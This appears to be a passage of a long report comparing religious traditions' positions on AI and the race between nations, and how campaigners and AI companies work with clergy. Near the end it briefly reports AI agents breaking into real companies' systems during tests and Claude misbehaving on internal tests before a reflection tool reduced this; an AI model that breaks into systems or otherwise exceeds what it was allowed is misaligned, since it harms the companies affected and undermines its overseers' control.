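Rabbi David Rosen, a former chief rabbi of Ireland, is one of the network's co-presidents. He thinks that ethics is in a permanent "game of catch-up" with technology because inventors chase profit, and that religious leaders have to get involved early, before people become too "intoxicated" by the tools to listen. He admits his movement has "not been particularly good at marrying our wisdom to political action". Rosen blames money more than nationalism. He advises the Abrahamic Family House, which has a mosque, church and synagogue on one site in Abu Dhabi. The country has large AI plans of its own, but his comments on AI do not obviously favor his hosts.

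Judaism has no central leader, as Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026) points out, so neither Rosen nor anyone else speaks for the whole religion. Sara Wolkenfeld, of the online library Sefaria, said of AI that "it's not clear whose job it is to think about this". Jewish law develops partly through responsa, the written answers that rabbis give to legal questions, which bind only the communities that accept the authority of the rabbi or committee that wrote them.

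Two American Jewish movements have issued responsa on AI. Faith & Technology's *What Jewish Law Has Said About Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Conservative movement's law committee took up the subject in 2019. Reform rabbis have since answered a question about AI and authorship, which CCAR's *The Reform Jewish Quarterly Fall 2025* (2025) lists as Responsum 5784.2. Whether a rabbi may sign a sermon written by a chatbot matters to a congregation, but the answer doesn't help a president decide whether to slow AI development.

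The strictest rulings come from the Haredim, the most traditional Orthodox Jews. Sapir's *Jewish Technophobia* reports that 25 of their rabbis banned AI chatbots in June 2023 because they thought the answers were full of heresy. Keene's *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* reports that more than a dozen leaders later met in Lakewood, New Jersey, and that Haredi and Hasidic leaders announced an emergency fast day. In May 2026 Aaron Teitelbaum, who leads one of the two branches of the Satmar Hasidim, said that people who use AI were "descending directly into hell" (Tikvah, 2026).

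These rabbis have more power over their followers than most signers of open letters do, because a Haredi family that ignores them may struggle to find a school for its children. But their ban covers the use of AI and not its development. Losing Satmar customers will have little effect on OpenAI, and a ban of this kind requires no action from the American or Chinese governments.

Other Orthodox rabbis are much calmer. Pinchas Goldschmidt, president of the Conference of European Rabbis, worries about AI, but in *The creeping dangers of AI* he advises trusting that the world is developing for the good. Rabbi Mordechai Lightstone, who runs a Hasidic programme for technology workers, is an advocate of AI but warns that treating it as a being with a soul would turn a tool into an idol.

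#### The Golem and the Sabbath

Weisz, who signed the Rome Call, writes in *The Illusion of Algor-Ethics* (The Times of Israel, 2026) that he began a talk at the Vatican on the dangers of AI with the story of the Golem of Prague. In the legend, Rabbi Judah Loew makes a man out of clay and brings him to life to protect the city's Jews from attack. In some versions, the creature runs wild and Loew has to remove the holy word that animates it.

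The Golem story fits the AI race better than most warnings about proud inventors, because Rabbi Loew isn't greedy or vain. He wants to defend his people from danger, which is also the best motive for wanting one's own country to win the race. He still loses control of the Golem, but he has an advantage over AI developers because he knows how to switch it off.

Weisz has closer ties to a state than Rosen does. The Chief Rabbinate is an Israeli government institution, and Israel builds and uses military AI. According to Richardson, David Zvi Kalman, who studies Judaism and technology, told the G20 Interfaith Forum that Jewish leaders cannot discuss AI without discussing recent wars and the use of AI in them.

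Kalman expects the most distinctive Jewish contribution to come from what communities do together rather than from theology. His example is the Sabbath, when observant Jews put away their phones and computers for about 25 hours each week. A shopkeeper who closes on Saturday loses customers to competitors who stay open, but not if every shop closes. This is close to the case for a coordinated slowdown in AI. However, the Sabbath works because neighbours share a belief and can see who is observing it, and neither is true of American and Chinese laboratories.

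### Islam: trustees, jurists and governments

In the Qur'an, God tells the angels that he will place a *khalifa* on earth, a word that many Muslims understand as a deputy or trustee. The angels ask whether he means to put someone there who will shed blood. Another verse describes a trust that the heavens, the earth and the mountains were afraid to accept. Humanity accepted it, and the verse calls humanity unjust and ignorant.

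This resembles the Christian view that the image of God is an office, but the Qur'an places the doubts about the office-holder next to the appointment. Trustees may use what they hold, but they must account for it and may not gamble with it. A Muslim who thinks a race to superintelligence carries a real risk of catastrophe could therefore reject it as a breach of trust, even if the most likely result is good, while one who thinks the risk is tiny could see a duty to develop AI for the people in his care.

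Resolution 258 of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy is the nearest thing to an authoritative Muslim text on AI. Fiqh is Islamic jurisprudence, and the academy is a council of jurists under the Organization of Islamic Cooperation, a body of 57 mostly Muslim states. Muftis and Islamic banks pay attention to its rulings, but individual Muslims may follow other scholars.

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rules that developing and using AI is permissible by default, subject to six conditions. AI must have lawful purposes, bring benefit and prevent harm, avoid insulting religions, protect information and rights, pose no threat to "individual, societal, or national security", and meet standards of honesty and transparency.

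Muslim jurists usually treat worldly things as permitted until someone shows a reason to forbid them, so the burden falls on whoever wants a ban. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence instead puts the burden on developers, who would have to wait until scientists agree that the machine is safe. A jurist could still reach a similar prohibition through the second condition, since a well-known maxim of Islamic law puts preventing harm ahead of gaining benefits. The academy didn't reach that prohibition, and it didn't mention superintelligence or rivalry between states.

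The condition on national security could support opposing arguments. A jurist might cite it against an uncontrollable system, while a minister might cite it against an app that dissidents use, or argue that lacking powerful AI puts a country's security at risk. The academy also recommended studying whether the law should give AI legal personality, an idea that American religious leaders firmly rejected in December 2026.

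#### Who hosts the scholars

Most of the main Muslim texts have close links to governments. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's session in Doha opened under the patronage of Qatar's prime minister, according to the academy's *Academy News Issue N56* (2025). Later that year, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic.

At the session, the jurists reviewed a charter written jointly by ICESCO, an organisation for education, science and culture in the Islamic world, and the Saudi Data and AI Authority, which is in charge of Saudi Arabia's AI strategy. ICESCO's *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026) reports that 53 member countries approved it in March 2025, and that the academy's session recognised it as a "moral and strategic compass". The word "strategic" suggests that the charter's aims are not only moral. Two months after the member countries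 approved it, Saudi Arabia launched a state-owned AI company, Humain.

The Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace is similar. Bin Bayyah founded it in 2014 under the patronage of the Emirati foreign minister, and he chairs the council that issues official fatwas (legal opinions) in the United Arab Emirates. The country appointed a minister for AI in 2017, before almost any other country, and wants to be a world leader in the technology. Bin Bayyah was famous for his scholarship well before any of this, and he may sincerely believe everything he has said about AI, but his position would make it very awkward for him to call for a halt.

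Malaysia goes further by making religion part of the product. The G20 Interfaith Forum lists a government framework for AI that complies with sharia (Islamic law) and points to a collaboration between the state's Islamic affairs department and a Malaysian company, Zetrix AI. There is a good religious reason for such a project, since a chatbot trained mostly on English websites may misquote the Qur'an or recommend a loan with interest, which Islamic law forbids. The project also makes commercial sense, because a model that observant Muslims trust could find customers from Morocco to Indonesia.

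*The Muslim world should develop halal AI ecosystems* (2025), an opinion article in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, makes the case for ambition most openly. It calls reliance on foreign systems a "strategic risk" and proposes a council of scholars, technologists and ethicists to issue fatwas on AI. The council's aim would be "not to limit innovation but to accelerate it responsibly", which Johnnie Moore and the other evangelicals who wrote to President Trump could also have endorsed. The article has no religious authority, but it helps explain why a government might pay for religious guidance on AI.

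A country may build its own AI model to avoid depending on California or Shenzhen, not only to gain dominance. Pope Leo wants poorer countries to be able to do roughly this.

Muslim scholars outside these institutions have been freer to object. Yaqub Chaudhary, a visiting scholar at Cambridge, argues that individuals and communities must keep a right to refuse AI, and warns that it could become an instrument of power or an object of something like worship. Such a right would limit governments as well as companies. Mayssoun Olabi, a Muslim journalist, thinks the question is how people use AI, and warns them not to ask it for religious rulings. Both speak for themselves, and a devout Muslim could follow either of them or the academy.

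### Hindu movements and India's summit

Hinduism has no creed that all Hindus accept and no council that could adopt a position on AI, so individual movements and teachers speak for their own followers. One of the most active on AI is the Gayatri Pariwar, a spiritual movement based in Haridwar. The G20 Interfaith Forum's inventory lists an event with Indian ministers, a major session at India's AI summit in 2026 and a speech by Chinmay Pandya, one of the movement's leaders. At a conference in Haridwar, Om Birla, the Speaker of the lower house of India's parliament, called for ethical AI rooted in spiritual wisdom.

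The summit was a government event, but Richardson includes its final declaration under Hindu concerns because it appealed to principles of welfare and universal happiness. Richardson lists the declaration's seven pillars, which include wider access to AI resources, economic growth, trusted AI and innovation. The declaration also has three "sutras", on people, planet and progress. A sutra is a short saying that sums up a teaching, and many classic Hindu texts are collections of them.

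The declaration shows that a government can use religious language to make a national programme attractive. India had approved about $1.2 billion for its AI programme in 2024. It would be a mistake to treat the declaration as Hindu teaching, since its drafters were acting as officials and India is a secular republic with roughly 200 million Muslim citizens. The principles are not exclusively Hindu either, since the Buddha sent out his first monks for the welfare and happiness of many people.

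The Gayatri Pariwar's events don't amount to a demand that India win anything, but the movement lends ministers some credibility by sharing its platform with them. In return, its place at the summit gives it a larger audience. Pandya could use that place to ask for limits, as Rodriguez and Moore did with Trump.

Hindu scripture could support a different attitude to winning. In the Bhagavad Gita, the warrior Arjuna doesn't want to fight his own relatives, and the god Krishna tells him to do his duty without attachment to the result. An Indian official could read this as advice to compete in AI, because Krishna does want Arjuna to fight. The passage is harder to read as advice that "we must win", because someone who isn't attached to victory can stop when their duty changes.

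### Sikhs have the institutions but no statement

Sikhs are better placed than Hindus to adopt a common position. The Shiromani Gurdwara Parbandhak Committee (SGPC) manages the main gurdwaras, or Sikh temples, in Punjab under a 1925 law, and Sikh voters elect most of its members. The Akal Takht in Amritsar, the highest seat of Sikh authority on worldly matters, can issue edicts to Sikhs everywhere. Even so, there is no single official Sikh statement on AI, as Richardson says.

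The G20 Interfaith Forum records that the SGPC held a consultation before India's summit about the problems that AI-generated content causes for the faith. Sikhs honour their scripture, the Guru Granth Sahib, as a living Guru, so a verse invented by a chatbot is more serious than a misquotation from an ordinary book. The consultation aimed to protect the religion and neither supported nor opposed India's AI ambitions. The SGPC depends on Indian law for its powers, but it has often quarrelled with governments in Delhi.

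A former general secretary of the SGPC signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which tells us about her and not about the committee.

Richardson's account of Sikh ethics relies largely on one scholar, Jasjit Singh, who argues that tools are acceptable if they lead people towards good outcomes and communal harmony. Singh also stresses *seva*, service without expectation of reward. Sikhs' daily prayer is a better basis for a general claim, because all Sikhs know it. It ends with a request for *sarbat da bhala*, the good of everyone. A Sikh could use this to criticise a government that wants a brighter future only for its own citizens, though the prayer doesn't specify which policy would bring about that future.

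### Buddhism: interdependence and suffering

Buddhists hold that nothing exists independently, because everything arises from causes and conditions. They also teach that suffering comes from greed, hatred and delusion. In the AI race, a government that tries to make itself safe by frightening its rival will cause the rival to speed up, and so make itself less safe. A Buddhist would see greed in the wish to dominate and delusion in the belief that one country's security can be separate from another's.

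The Buddhist aim of reducing suffering is a less clear guide to how fast AI should be developed. Delayed cures and a catastrophe would both cause suffering, so Buddhists have to estimate the risks like everyone else.

Buddhists extend their concern to all beings that can suffer, whereas some Christians base human worth on the image of God. Many Buddhists doubt that a machine could be conscious, but if one were, its suffering would count whether or not it was considered human.

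In October 2025 the Dalai Lama convened more than 120 scholars, scientists and policymakers for a dialogue on minds, AI and ethics, organised by the Mind & Life Institute, which he helped to found. The dialogue produced no ruling. The Dalai Lama is the most famous living Buddhist, but he has no authority over monks in Thailand or Japan. He has lived in India as a refugee since 1959 and depends on its goodwill, while China regards him as an enemy, and both countries have AI ambitions.

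Richardson describes a split among Buddhists. Those influenced by the West tend to stress existential risk and see AI as amplifying greed and ignorance. Some in Asia are more interested in how people and machines might develop together, and welcome inventions such as robot monks. The Buddhism & AI Initiative collects and supports work on the subject but does not represent any Buddhist order. Its chief executive, Chris Scammell, contributed to Richardson's draft.

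Peaceful doctrines do not make religious institutions independent of the state. Many Japanese Zen leaders supported their country's wars before 1945 and justified them on Buddhist grounds. The Japanese Buddhists who spoke at Hiroshima belong to a tradition in which this history is well known.

Shinto leaders also signed in Hiroshima, as Khaleej Times reported, but there is little other evidence of a Shinto position. Richardson's section on Shinto relies mainly on Audrey Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan, who can't speak for Japan's shrines. Tang compares a good AI to a *kami*, a spirit that looks after a particular river or village. Because a *kami*'s role is local, the comparison supports having many modest systems rather than one powerful one.

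### What Chinese religious bodies can say

China recognises five religions: Buddhism, Taoism, Islam, Protestantism and Catholicism. Each has official associations that answer to the state. The Communist Party took direct control of religious affairs in 2018, and rules from 2021 require clergy to support the party's leadership. Since 2022, religious groups have needed a licence to publish religious content online. The government has said since 2017 that it wants China to lead the world in AI by 2030.

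A statement from one of these associations in favour of China's AI programme would therefore be weak evidence of what Chinese Buddhists or Muslims think. A cautious statement wouldn't be much better evidence, because an association that asked for AI to stay under human control would be repeating what Xi Jinping said in Washington in September 2026. Only a statement that contradicted the party would be good evidence of independent belief, and the person who made it would probably lose his post.

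Religious leaders depend on their governments to different degrees. American evangelicals who advise a president may lose his favour if they criticise him, but they keep their churches. A member of Israel's Chief Rabbinate or an Emirati official has more to lose, and a Chinese imam more still. This dependence doesn't make their statements false, but statements that go against their government's interest deserve more weight, and omissions deserve less.

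### Orthodox churches between Moscow and Constantinople

Patriarch Kirill of Moscow, who leads the largest Orthodox church, warned of apocalyptic risks from AI in September 2024. The state broadcaster RT carried his remarks, and the G20 Interfaith Forum lists them. His language was as alarming as any used by campaigners for a ban on superintelligence. Russia's government has other priorities. President Putin told schoolchildren in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and in November 2026 his diplomats blocked talks on a treaty to limit autonomous weapons.

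Kirill has supported Putin's war in Ukraine, and in March 2024 an assembly that he heads called it a holy war. A patriarch who saw AI as a sign of the apocalypse might be expected to tell his own government to stop putting it in weapons. A general warning carries much less risk, especially when most of the leading AI companies are American. Directly criticizing the government could lead to exile, as it did for Goldschmidt, who was chief rabbi of Moscow until 2022, when he left Russia after refusing to support the war.

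The Ecumenical Patriarch's remarks don't bind other Orthodox Christians. Each Orthodox church governs itself, and the patriarch, based in Constantinople (Istanbul), ranks first in honour but can't give orders to the rest. The Russian Orthodox Church broke off communion with him in 2018 over the church in Ukraine, so a joint Orthodox statement on AI would need cooperation between churches that don't share the sacraments.

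The churches under Constantinople have approached AI mostly through study. The Greek Orthodox Archdiocese of America set up a working group on AI and theology, which was linked to a report in February 2025, and Archbishop Makarios of Australia spoke on the subject at a conference in Athens. This work does not amount to a policy on the race between nations. Unlike Kirill's church, these bodies do not depend on a government that is trying to lead in AI.

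Orthodox theology has its own standard of progress. Many of the Greek Fathers distinguished the image of God, which everyone has, from the likeness of God, which people grow into through prayer, repentance and love. Elizabeta Kitanovich, the theologian who contributed the Orthodox view to Richardson's draft, applies this distinction to machines. She argues that an AI can't bear responsibility because it can't repent, and that intelligence without conscience and love is dangerous. By this standard, a nation could lead the world in computing and make no progress, though a government that accepted the standard might still want the technology for defence.

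### African churches and a Nigerian coalition

African religious leaders are mostly outsiders to the AI race, since no African country is close to building the most powerful models. Leo fears that poor countries will have to depend on systems from abroad, and African countries probably will, whether the United States or China wins.

The All Africa Conference of Churches, a Nairobi-based fellowship of mostly Protestant and Orthodox churches, held a consultation on AI with the Future of Life Institute in 2025. A consultation can inform the member churches but doesn't commit them to a position.

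Religious groups in Nigeria have gone further. The country is divided fairly evenly between Christians and Muslims, and religious violence has killed many thousands of people, so joint statements there are harder to arrange and mean more. The G20 Interfaith Forum reports that a Nigeria Religious Coalition on AI began work in 2024, and the coalition's members have asked for firm regulation. The Christian Council of Nigeria and Jama'atu Nasril Islam, an umbrella body for Muslims, have jointly warned that AI may become a "digital idol". Nigeria's Catholic bishops have also published warnings and proposed principles for using AI in schools.

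These bodies want their government to regulate AI, and they haven't asked it to join the race. Nigeria has AI ambitions, including a language model for Nigerian languages that ministers announced in 2024, but religious leaders there have little reason to fear that regulation would keep the country from winning the race.

Fear of idolatry is common to many of these traditions. Lightstone, Kitanovich, Chaudhary and the Nigerians all express it, as did the Christians and Jews who signed the Rome Joint Statement in 2025. It comes naturally to religions that worship one God and forbid worshipping anything people have made. Hindus, who use images in worship, and Buddhists, who don't centre their practice on a creator, would need different words for the same worry. The charge of idolatry also fits national rivalry better than these leaders have noticed. A government that sacrifices safety, money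 and other people's interests to possess the most powerful machine is treating it much as the prophets said their neighbours treated idols.

### The positions compared

In this table, "ambition" means encouraging a country or group of countries to build up its own AI, and "restraint" means asking developers or governments to slow down or stop. A statement that only calls for ethical rules counts as neither.

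| Tradition | Text or event | Whom it commits | Ambition, restraint or neither | Link to a state with AI plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interfaith | Rome Call, 2020 to 2024 | Its signers | Neither | Some signers, in Israel and the UAE |
| Interfaith | Hiroshima Appeal, 2024 | The organisers | Restraint on weapons only | As above |
| Jewish | Conservative and Reform responsa | Communities that accept them | Neither | None |
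| Jewish | Haredi bans, from 2023 | The rabbis' followers | Restraint in use, not in development | None |
| Muslim | Fiqh Academy's Resolution 258, 2025 | Nobody automatically, though jurists respect it | Neither | Qatar was host, and member states stand behind the academy |
| Muslim | Malaysia's sharia-compliant framework | Those under the government's rules | Ambition, within religious limits | Direct |
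| Hindu | Gayatri Pariwar's events | Nobody; no body speaks for all Hindus | Neither, but friendly to India's programme | Close contact with ministers |
| Sikh | SGPC consultation | Nobody; no official statement exists | Neither | Powers under Indian law |
| Buddhist | Mind & Life dialogue, 2025 | Nobody | Neither | The Dalai Lama lives in India as a refugee |
| Orthodox | Kirill's warning, 2024 | Nobody outside his church, and it set no rule within it | Restraint in tone, with no known policy | Close to the Russian government |
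| Orthodox | Greek Archdiocese's working group | Nobody | Neither | None |
| African | Nigerian coalition, from 2024 | Its members | Neither; it wants regulation | Weak |

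## Who organises the statements, and what they have changed

Outsiders other than governments also have an interest in what religious leaders say about AI. Organisations with staff, contacts and their own aims have helped with many of the open letters, and AI companies have been inviting clergy to talk since 2025.

An organiser usually starts with a short draft, because busy people won't sign a long one. A few well-known names make it easier to recruit the rest. The organiser then puts the text on a website and sends it to journalists. None of this costs much, but it takes time and contacts that few churches have. The pastor of a small church has no policy staff, so the organiser can choose the subject, the date and most of the wording, while the pastor decides only whether to sign.

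| Text | Who led it | Who helped | The helper's own concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to President Trump, May 2025 | Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez | Future of Life Institute, which hosts the letter and sent it to journalists | Preventing uncontrollable AI |
| Letter to Congress on state AI laws, November 2025 | Word & Wisdom coalition | Americans for Responsible Innovation, which publicised it | Legal safeguards on AI |
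| Letter to Congress on autonomous weapons, April 2026 | A group of 20 signers | Americans for Responsible Innovation, which published it | Legal safeguards on AI |
| "Against Personhood for AI", December 2026 | Faith Family Technology Network | Institute for Family Studies, the network's sponsor | Marriage and family life |

### The campaigners behind the letters

The Future of Life Institute has been the most active of these helpers. Perrigo saw the letter to Trump as a sign of growing ties between religious groups and AI safety groups, which share some worries. Moore had founded a public relations firm and knew how to get publicity, but the institute could bring the letter to journalists who already covered AI.

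The institute also pays for religious outreach. It is supporting a project to write lessons on AI for clergy, with discussion guides, short videos and reading lists, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025). The first year's work is for non-denominational evangelical churches in Southern California and for mosques around San Francisco and Seattle. The project also plans to direct congregations to public consultations, so a church that takes the lessons may later write to a regulator. Whether this is education or recruitment depends on the lessons. A fair lesson would tell a pastor that some researchers think superintelligence is dangerous and others think it is far away.

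In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the institute tokens then worth several hundred million dollars. Churches don't fund its work on that scale.

The Future of Life Institute employs a liaison to American religious groups, Brian Boyd, who was one of the 20 people who wrote to Congress about autonomous weapons. Its chair, Max Tegmark, spoke to the World Council of Churches' online panel. The institute also held a consultation with the All Africa Conference of Churches and organised the October 2026 meeting of AI scientists with a papal academy. These bodies don't simply repeat its views, and the World Council has not endorsed its proposed ban. Still, the several churches that started discussing superintelligence within two years did not all discover the danger independently.

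According to Chow, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies and Brad Littlejohn run the Faith Family Technology Network as a weekly meeting of policy writers, technologists, academics and religious leaders. In 2025 its members wrote and circulated letters from faith leaders against preemption. They also kept in private contact with the team behind Steve Bannon's podcast, which was attacking preemption too. The Institute for Family Studies published the polls that found voters opposed to preemption by three to one.

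Trade associations work in much the same way, and there is nothing improper about it. But a senator who read the letter, saw the poll and heard the podcast might have thought three separate groups were complaining, when the same people were involved in all three.

The number of signatures can mislead too, because signatures show that respected clergy hold a view but not how common it is. Forty-three faith leaders signed the November 2025 letter to Congress, in a country with roughly 350,000 congregations, and nobody publishes a list of the clergy who declined to sign. An organiser with equally good contacts could probably find 43 ministers to sign the opposite letter.

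### The Faith-AI Covenant

On 30 April 2026, clergy and staff from AI companies met in New York for the first round of talks on a "Faith-AI Covenant", a set of shared principles for the industry. The Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, based in Geneva, organised the talks. The Decoder's *Anthropic and OpenAI sit down with religious leaders to seek ethical advice* reports that the alliance dates from 2018 and works with religious leaders on problems such as extremism and human trafficking. Its partner is the technology firm Precognition. IBTimes UK's *New York Hosts Inaugural Faith-AI Covenant Roundtable* reports that Precognition's chief executive, Joanna Shields, also chairs the covenant. She worked for Google and Facebook before entering British politics.

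Representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic met in private with religious groups, including the Archdiocese of Newark, the New York Board of Rabbis, the Sikh Coalition, the Hindu Temple Society of North America, the Greek Orthodox Archdiocese, Latter-day Saints and Baha'is. *Plans for global roundtables focus on moral boundaries of AI developing covenant* says the result will have no legal authority. Companies, religious bodies and policymakers would make voluntary commitments, and a steering group would monitor some of the outcomes.

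Shields argues that law is too slow: "Regulation moves in years; frontier AI moves in minutes." She is right about the speed, but a voluntary promise is weakest where rivals are racing. The covenant could work well for promises that require little sacrifice, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine, but badly for a promise to slow down.

A covenant between companies and the world's religions could also make laws less likely, because a company that has signed it can tell legislators it is already behaving well. Clergy who don't want to support that argument could insist that the covenant call for binding rules.

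Agreement among the religions won't be easy. Rabbi Diana Gerson, who took part in the New York meeting, said in CP24's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026) that "religious communities see priorities differently". Paris Guardian's *IAFSC organises meeting tomorrow for 'Faith and AI Compass Covenant' initiative* announced a second meeting for 26 June. The third seems to have been in Nairobi in October. Christian Daily International's *African faith leaders discuss AI safety and ethics at Nairobi roundtable* (2026) reports that it covered young people's well-being, radicalisation and the place of African languages in AI. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *سنغافورة تستضيف غداً الاجتماع الرابع لمبادرة "ميثاق بوصلة الإيمان والذكاء الاصطناعي"* (2026) announced the fourth for Singapore on 4 December.

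The organisers also plan a round in China and a closing summit in Abu Dhabi. The Chinese round would matter most for the race between nations, because whatever American companies promise clergy in New York, they will still worry about rivals in Shenzhen who did not attend.

### What Anthropic asked the clergy

Anthropic has done more than other AI companies, at least in public, to seek out religious thinkers. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026) carries a New York Times investigation by Elizabeth Dias, who interviewed 20 of the people involved. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who later spoke at the launch of Pope Leo's encyclical, began contacting religious thinkers in the autumn of 2025. He grew up among evangelicals in Toronto and has since left Christianity.

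Dias found two purposes in the meetings. Olah wanted to learn how religious traditions form good character, so that the company could train its Claude models to behave well. He and his colleagues also wanted to raise the possibility that Claude is conscious. Over dinner in April 2026, Rabbi Mois Navon, an Orthodox scholar and former computer engineer, realised that his hosts were "relating to it like a conscious being". The best-documented change of mind in these meetings was among the guests, many of whom had arrived as sceptics. Some stayed uneasy, many came to take the question seriously, and at least a few were converted.

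Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, found her group's discussion with Anthropic more rigorous than those she had had with other technology companies. Fauria (2026), in *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion*, reports that Anthropic's staff explained their models in plain terms to the group, Christians from several denominations, and then listened. The questions ranged from whether humans have souls to whether eight-year-olds should learn to read with a chatbot. Meta, Google and Amazon have also sent people to meet the Vatican.

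Secrecy is a problem, however, because many of Anthropic's guests had to sign agreements not to reveal its unpublished research. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons for such agreements, and these didn't stop 20 people from talking to a reporter. But Anthropic can tell the public that it has consulted clergy, even though some of them can't tell their congregations everything they heard. If a minister learned something alarming about a model, the agreement might keep him from giving the warning people expect of him.

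So much advice is also hard for a company to use. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, objects that this treats religion as a rule book, which suits some faiths better than others. Paolo Carozza, a law professor on Meta's Oversight Board, worries that AI mixes the traditions together and "makes sense of none of it". Their objections also apply to the AI race, because a chatbot can describe opposing positions but can't average them into a policy. For example, one Christian tells the president that America must win, while another wants nobody to build the most powerful machines.

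### Are campaigners and companies borrowing moral authority?

People trust clergy partly because clergy don't seem to have anything to gain. A campaign group gets some of that trust when a minister makes its argument, and so does a company when its co-founder sits beside the pope. Critics call this capture, meaning that religious leaders end up serving interests they ought to judge.

Boyd told the Associated Press, whose story CP24 republished, that there was "some aspect of PR" to the companies' interest, though he also thought some of their staff were sincere. He is not a neutral judge, because his employer wants the same clergy on its side. Rumman Chowdhury, a US science envoy for AI under President Biden, called the meetings at best a distraction. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Has Added Several More Religions* suggested that Anthropic wanted to show the world it had tried everything.

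The timing of Anthropic's outreach is some evidence against this suspicion. The outreach became widely known after the company's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, when moral allies would have been useful, but Olah had started it months earlier.

Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, makes the more serious criticism that talks about making AI good assume companies will build it, when people ought to ask whether they want it built at all. A pastor who thinks nobody should build Claude's more powerful successors can say so at a seminar on Claude's character, but the company invited him to discuss something else.

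The usual defence is that these alliances are open. The letter to Trump is on the Future of Life Institute's website, and the title of the announcement of the lessons for churches and mosques names the institute as the funder. This is a good answer to suspicions of a plot, although a churchgoer who reads about a letter in the newspaper may never learn who circulated it. It is a weaker defence of private meetings with companies. Clergy sometimes prefer privacy too. *Closed-door meetings and chatbot sermons* (Pho, 2026) reports that San Francisco pastors and rabbis discussed AI on 29 October 2026 at a meeting that barred the press.

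Companies and governments were helping religious leaders organise well before Anthropic's dinners. Thirty British faith and civil society leaders met in 2023 to prepare a letter for the government's AI Safety Summit. Theos' *Letter AI Faith and Civil Society Commission* thanks the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and the Pontifical Academy for Life for their support, and Google for hosting.

Religious leaders can also reply that they had these concerns first. Christian peace groups were campaigning against autonomous weapons by 2014, American evangelicals issued principles on AI in 2019, and Catholic teaching on work goes back to 1891. This reply is convincing on war, work and human dignity.

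Campaigners probably supplied the demand for a ban on superintelligence, though the religions had their own reasons for accepting it. The Rome Call of 2020 doesn't mention superintelligence, and neither the evangelical principles nor the Southern Baptist resolution of 2023 called for a ban. Religious leaders began to endorse a conditional prohibition in the autumn of 2025, when AI researchers and campaigners were proposing one in almost the same words. Churches have often drawn on the work of campaigners. In the 1780s, ministers who preached against the slave trade relied on evidence that the campaigner Thomas Clarkson had collected from sailors, and their sermons aren't usually discounted for that.

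A practical way to look for capture is to check whether a statement includes anything that the group helping with it would rather leave out. The letter to Trump has such a line. It says that America must win the race, and the Future of Life Institute left this out of its own summary.

The encyclical passes more clearly. Hale (2026), in *NYT*, relays the New York Times' report that Olah saw an advance copy a few days before the launch and proposed withdrawing because of what Leo had written about machine consciousness. Leo did not give way, but Olah still came and told the audience that the moral questions raised by AI "are not questions a lab can answer". Hale adds that Anthropic then lobbied the pope's advisers. That is a reason for those advisers to say publicly whom they meet, though any company that disliked a papal text might lobby them.

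### Has any law changed?

To show that religious leaders influenced a decision, there must be evidence that a law, a company's policy or public opinion changed, and that the change probably wouldn't have happened, or not in the same form, without them. meetings with officials or appearances in the news aren't enough to show this.

The Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws almost unanimously a week after the first coalition letter. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also objected, and the margin was too large for any single group's letter to have decided the result. Religious pressure may have mattered earlier, when conservative senators were deciding how to vote. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation believes that faith leaders sway some members of Congress. MacKenzie's organisation works with such leaders, so MacKenzie has relevant knowledge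 but also a stake in the claim.

There is better evidence of religious influence on a bill about AI companions, the chatbots that act as friends or lovers. Chow reports that a working group from the Faith Family Technology Network shaped the final text of the bill Senator Josh Hawley introduced, which goes beyond access. But a bill changes the law only if it is enacted, and Hawley would probably have written some bill without the network. Parents had been pressing Congress to act, including Megan Garcia, whose teenage son Sewell Setzer killed himself in 2024 after becoming obsessed with a chatbot.

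The companion bill has almost nothing to do with the race between nations. Religious leaders have had plenty of access on that issue. Officials on Trump's AI task force are supposed to consult religious organisations, and Christian reported that the Catholic bishops met both technology leaders and lawmakers in September 2026. Yet Trump still promises undisputed American leadership, and he has adopted neither the pope's call to disarm AI nor the proposed ban on superintelligence.

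### Has any company changed its policy?

In June 2026, less than six weeks after Leo published his encyclical, two senior people at Anthropic called for a slowdown or pause in advanced AI. The timing is weak evidence that the encyclical influenced them, because they were mainly worried about AI systems that design their own successors, which AI researchers had been discussing for decades. Several chief executives endorsed a slower pace in September, after AI agents had broken into real companies' systems during tests. They had enough reasons to do so without the pope, though his support may have made it easier for them to speak.

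One way to find religious influence is to look for a change that only religious leaders had asked for. Christian reports that technology leaders recently announced ten principles for AI that echo Leo's call to put human dignity at the centre. This is weak evidence of his influence, because the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and most codes of AI ethics also refer to dignity. If a leading company gave poor countries a share of control over its models, or stopped trying to dominate its market, that would be stronger evidence that Leo had influenced it.

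Advice from scholars led to a small experiment at Anthropic. The company's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, who kept returning to the way a mentor can act as an outside conscience for someone under pressure to do wrong. Anthropic's researchers then gave Claude a tool for getting a short reminder of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task. Claude tended to use it just before consequential actions. When the researchers built the tool into the model's decision process, Claude misbehaved markedly less often on several internal tests.

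The researchers don't yet know whether the reminder itself helped or only the pause did. They could test this by giving Claude a tool that returns a neutral sentence, which would work just as well if only the pause mattered. Religious leaders can't claim much of the credit, because the idea came from a session with scholars of the mind and character, not from any religious statement. Still, the result is more definite than what most of the consultations have produced. Anthropic also took advice from religious thinkers on Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the model's values, but it hasn't said which passages they changed.

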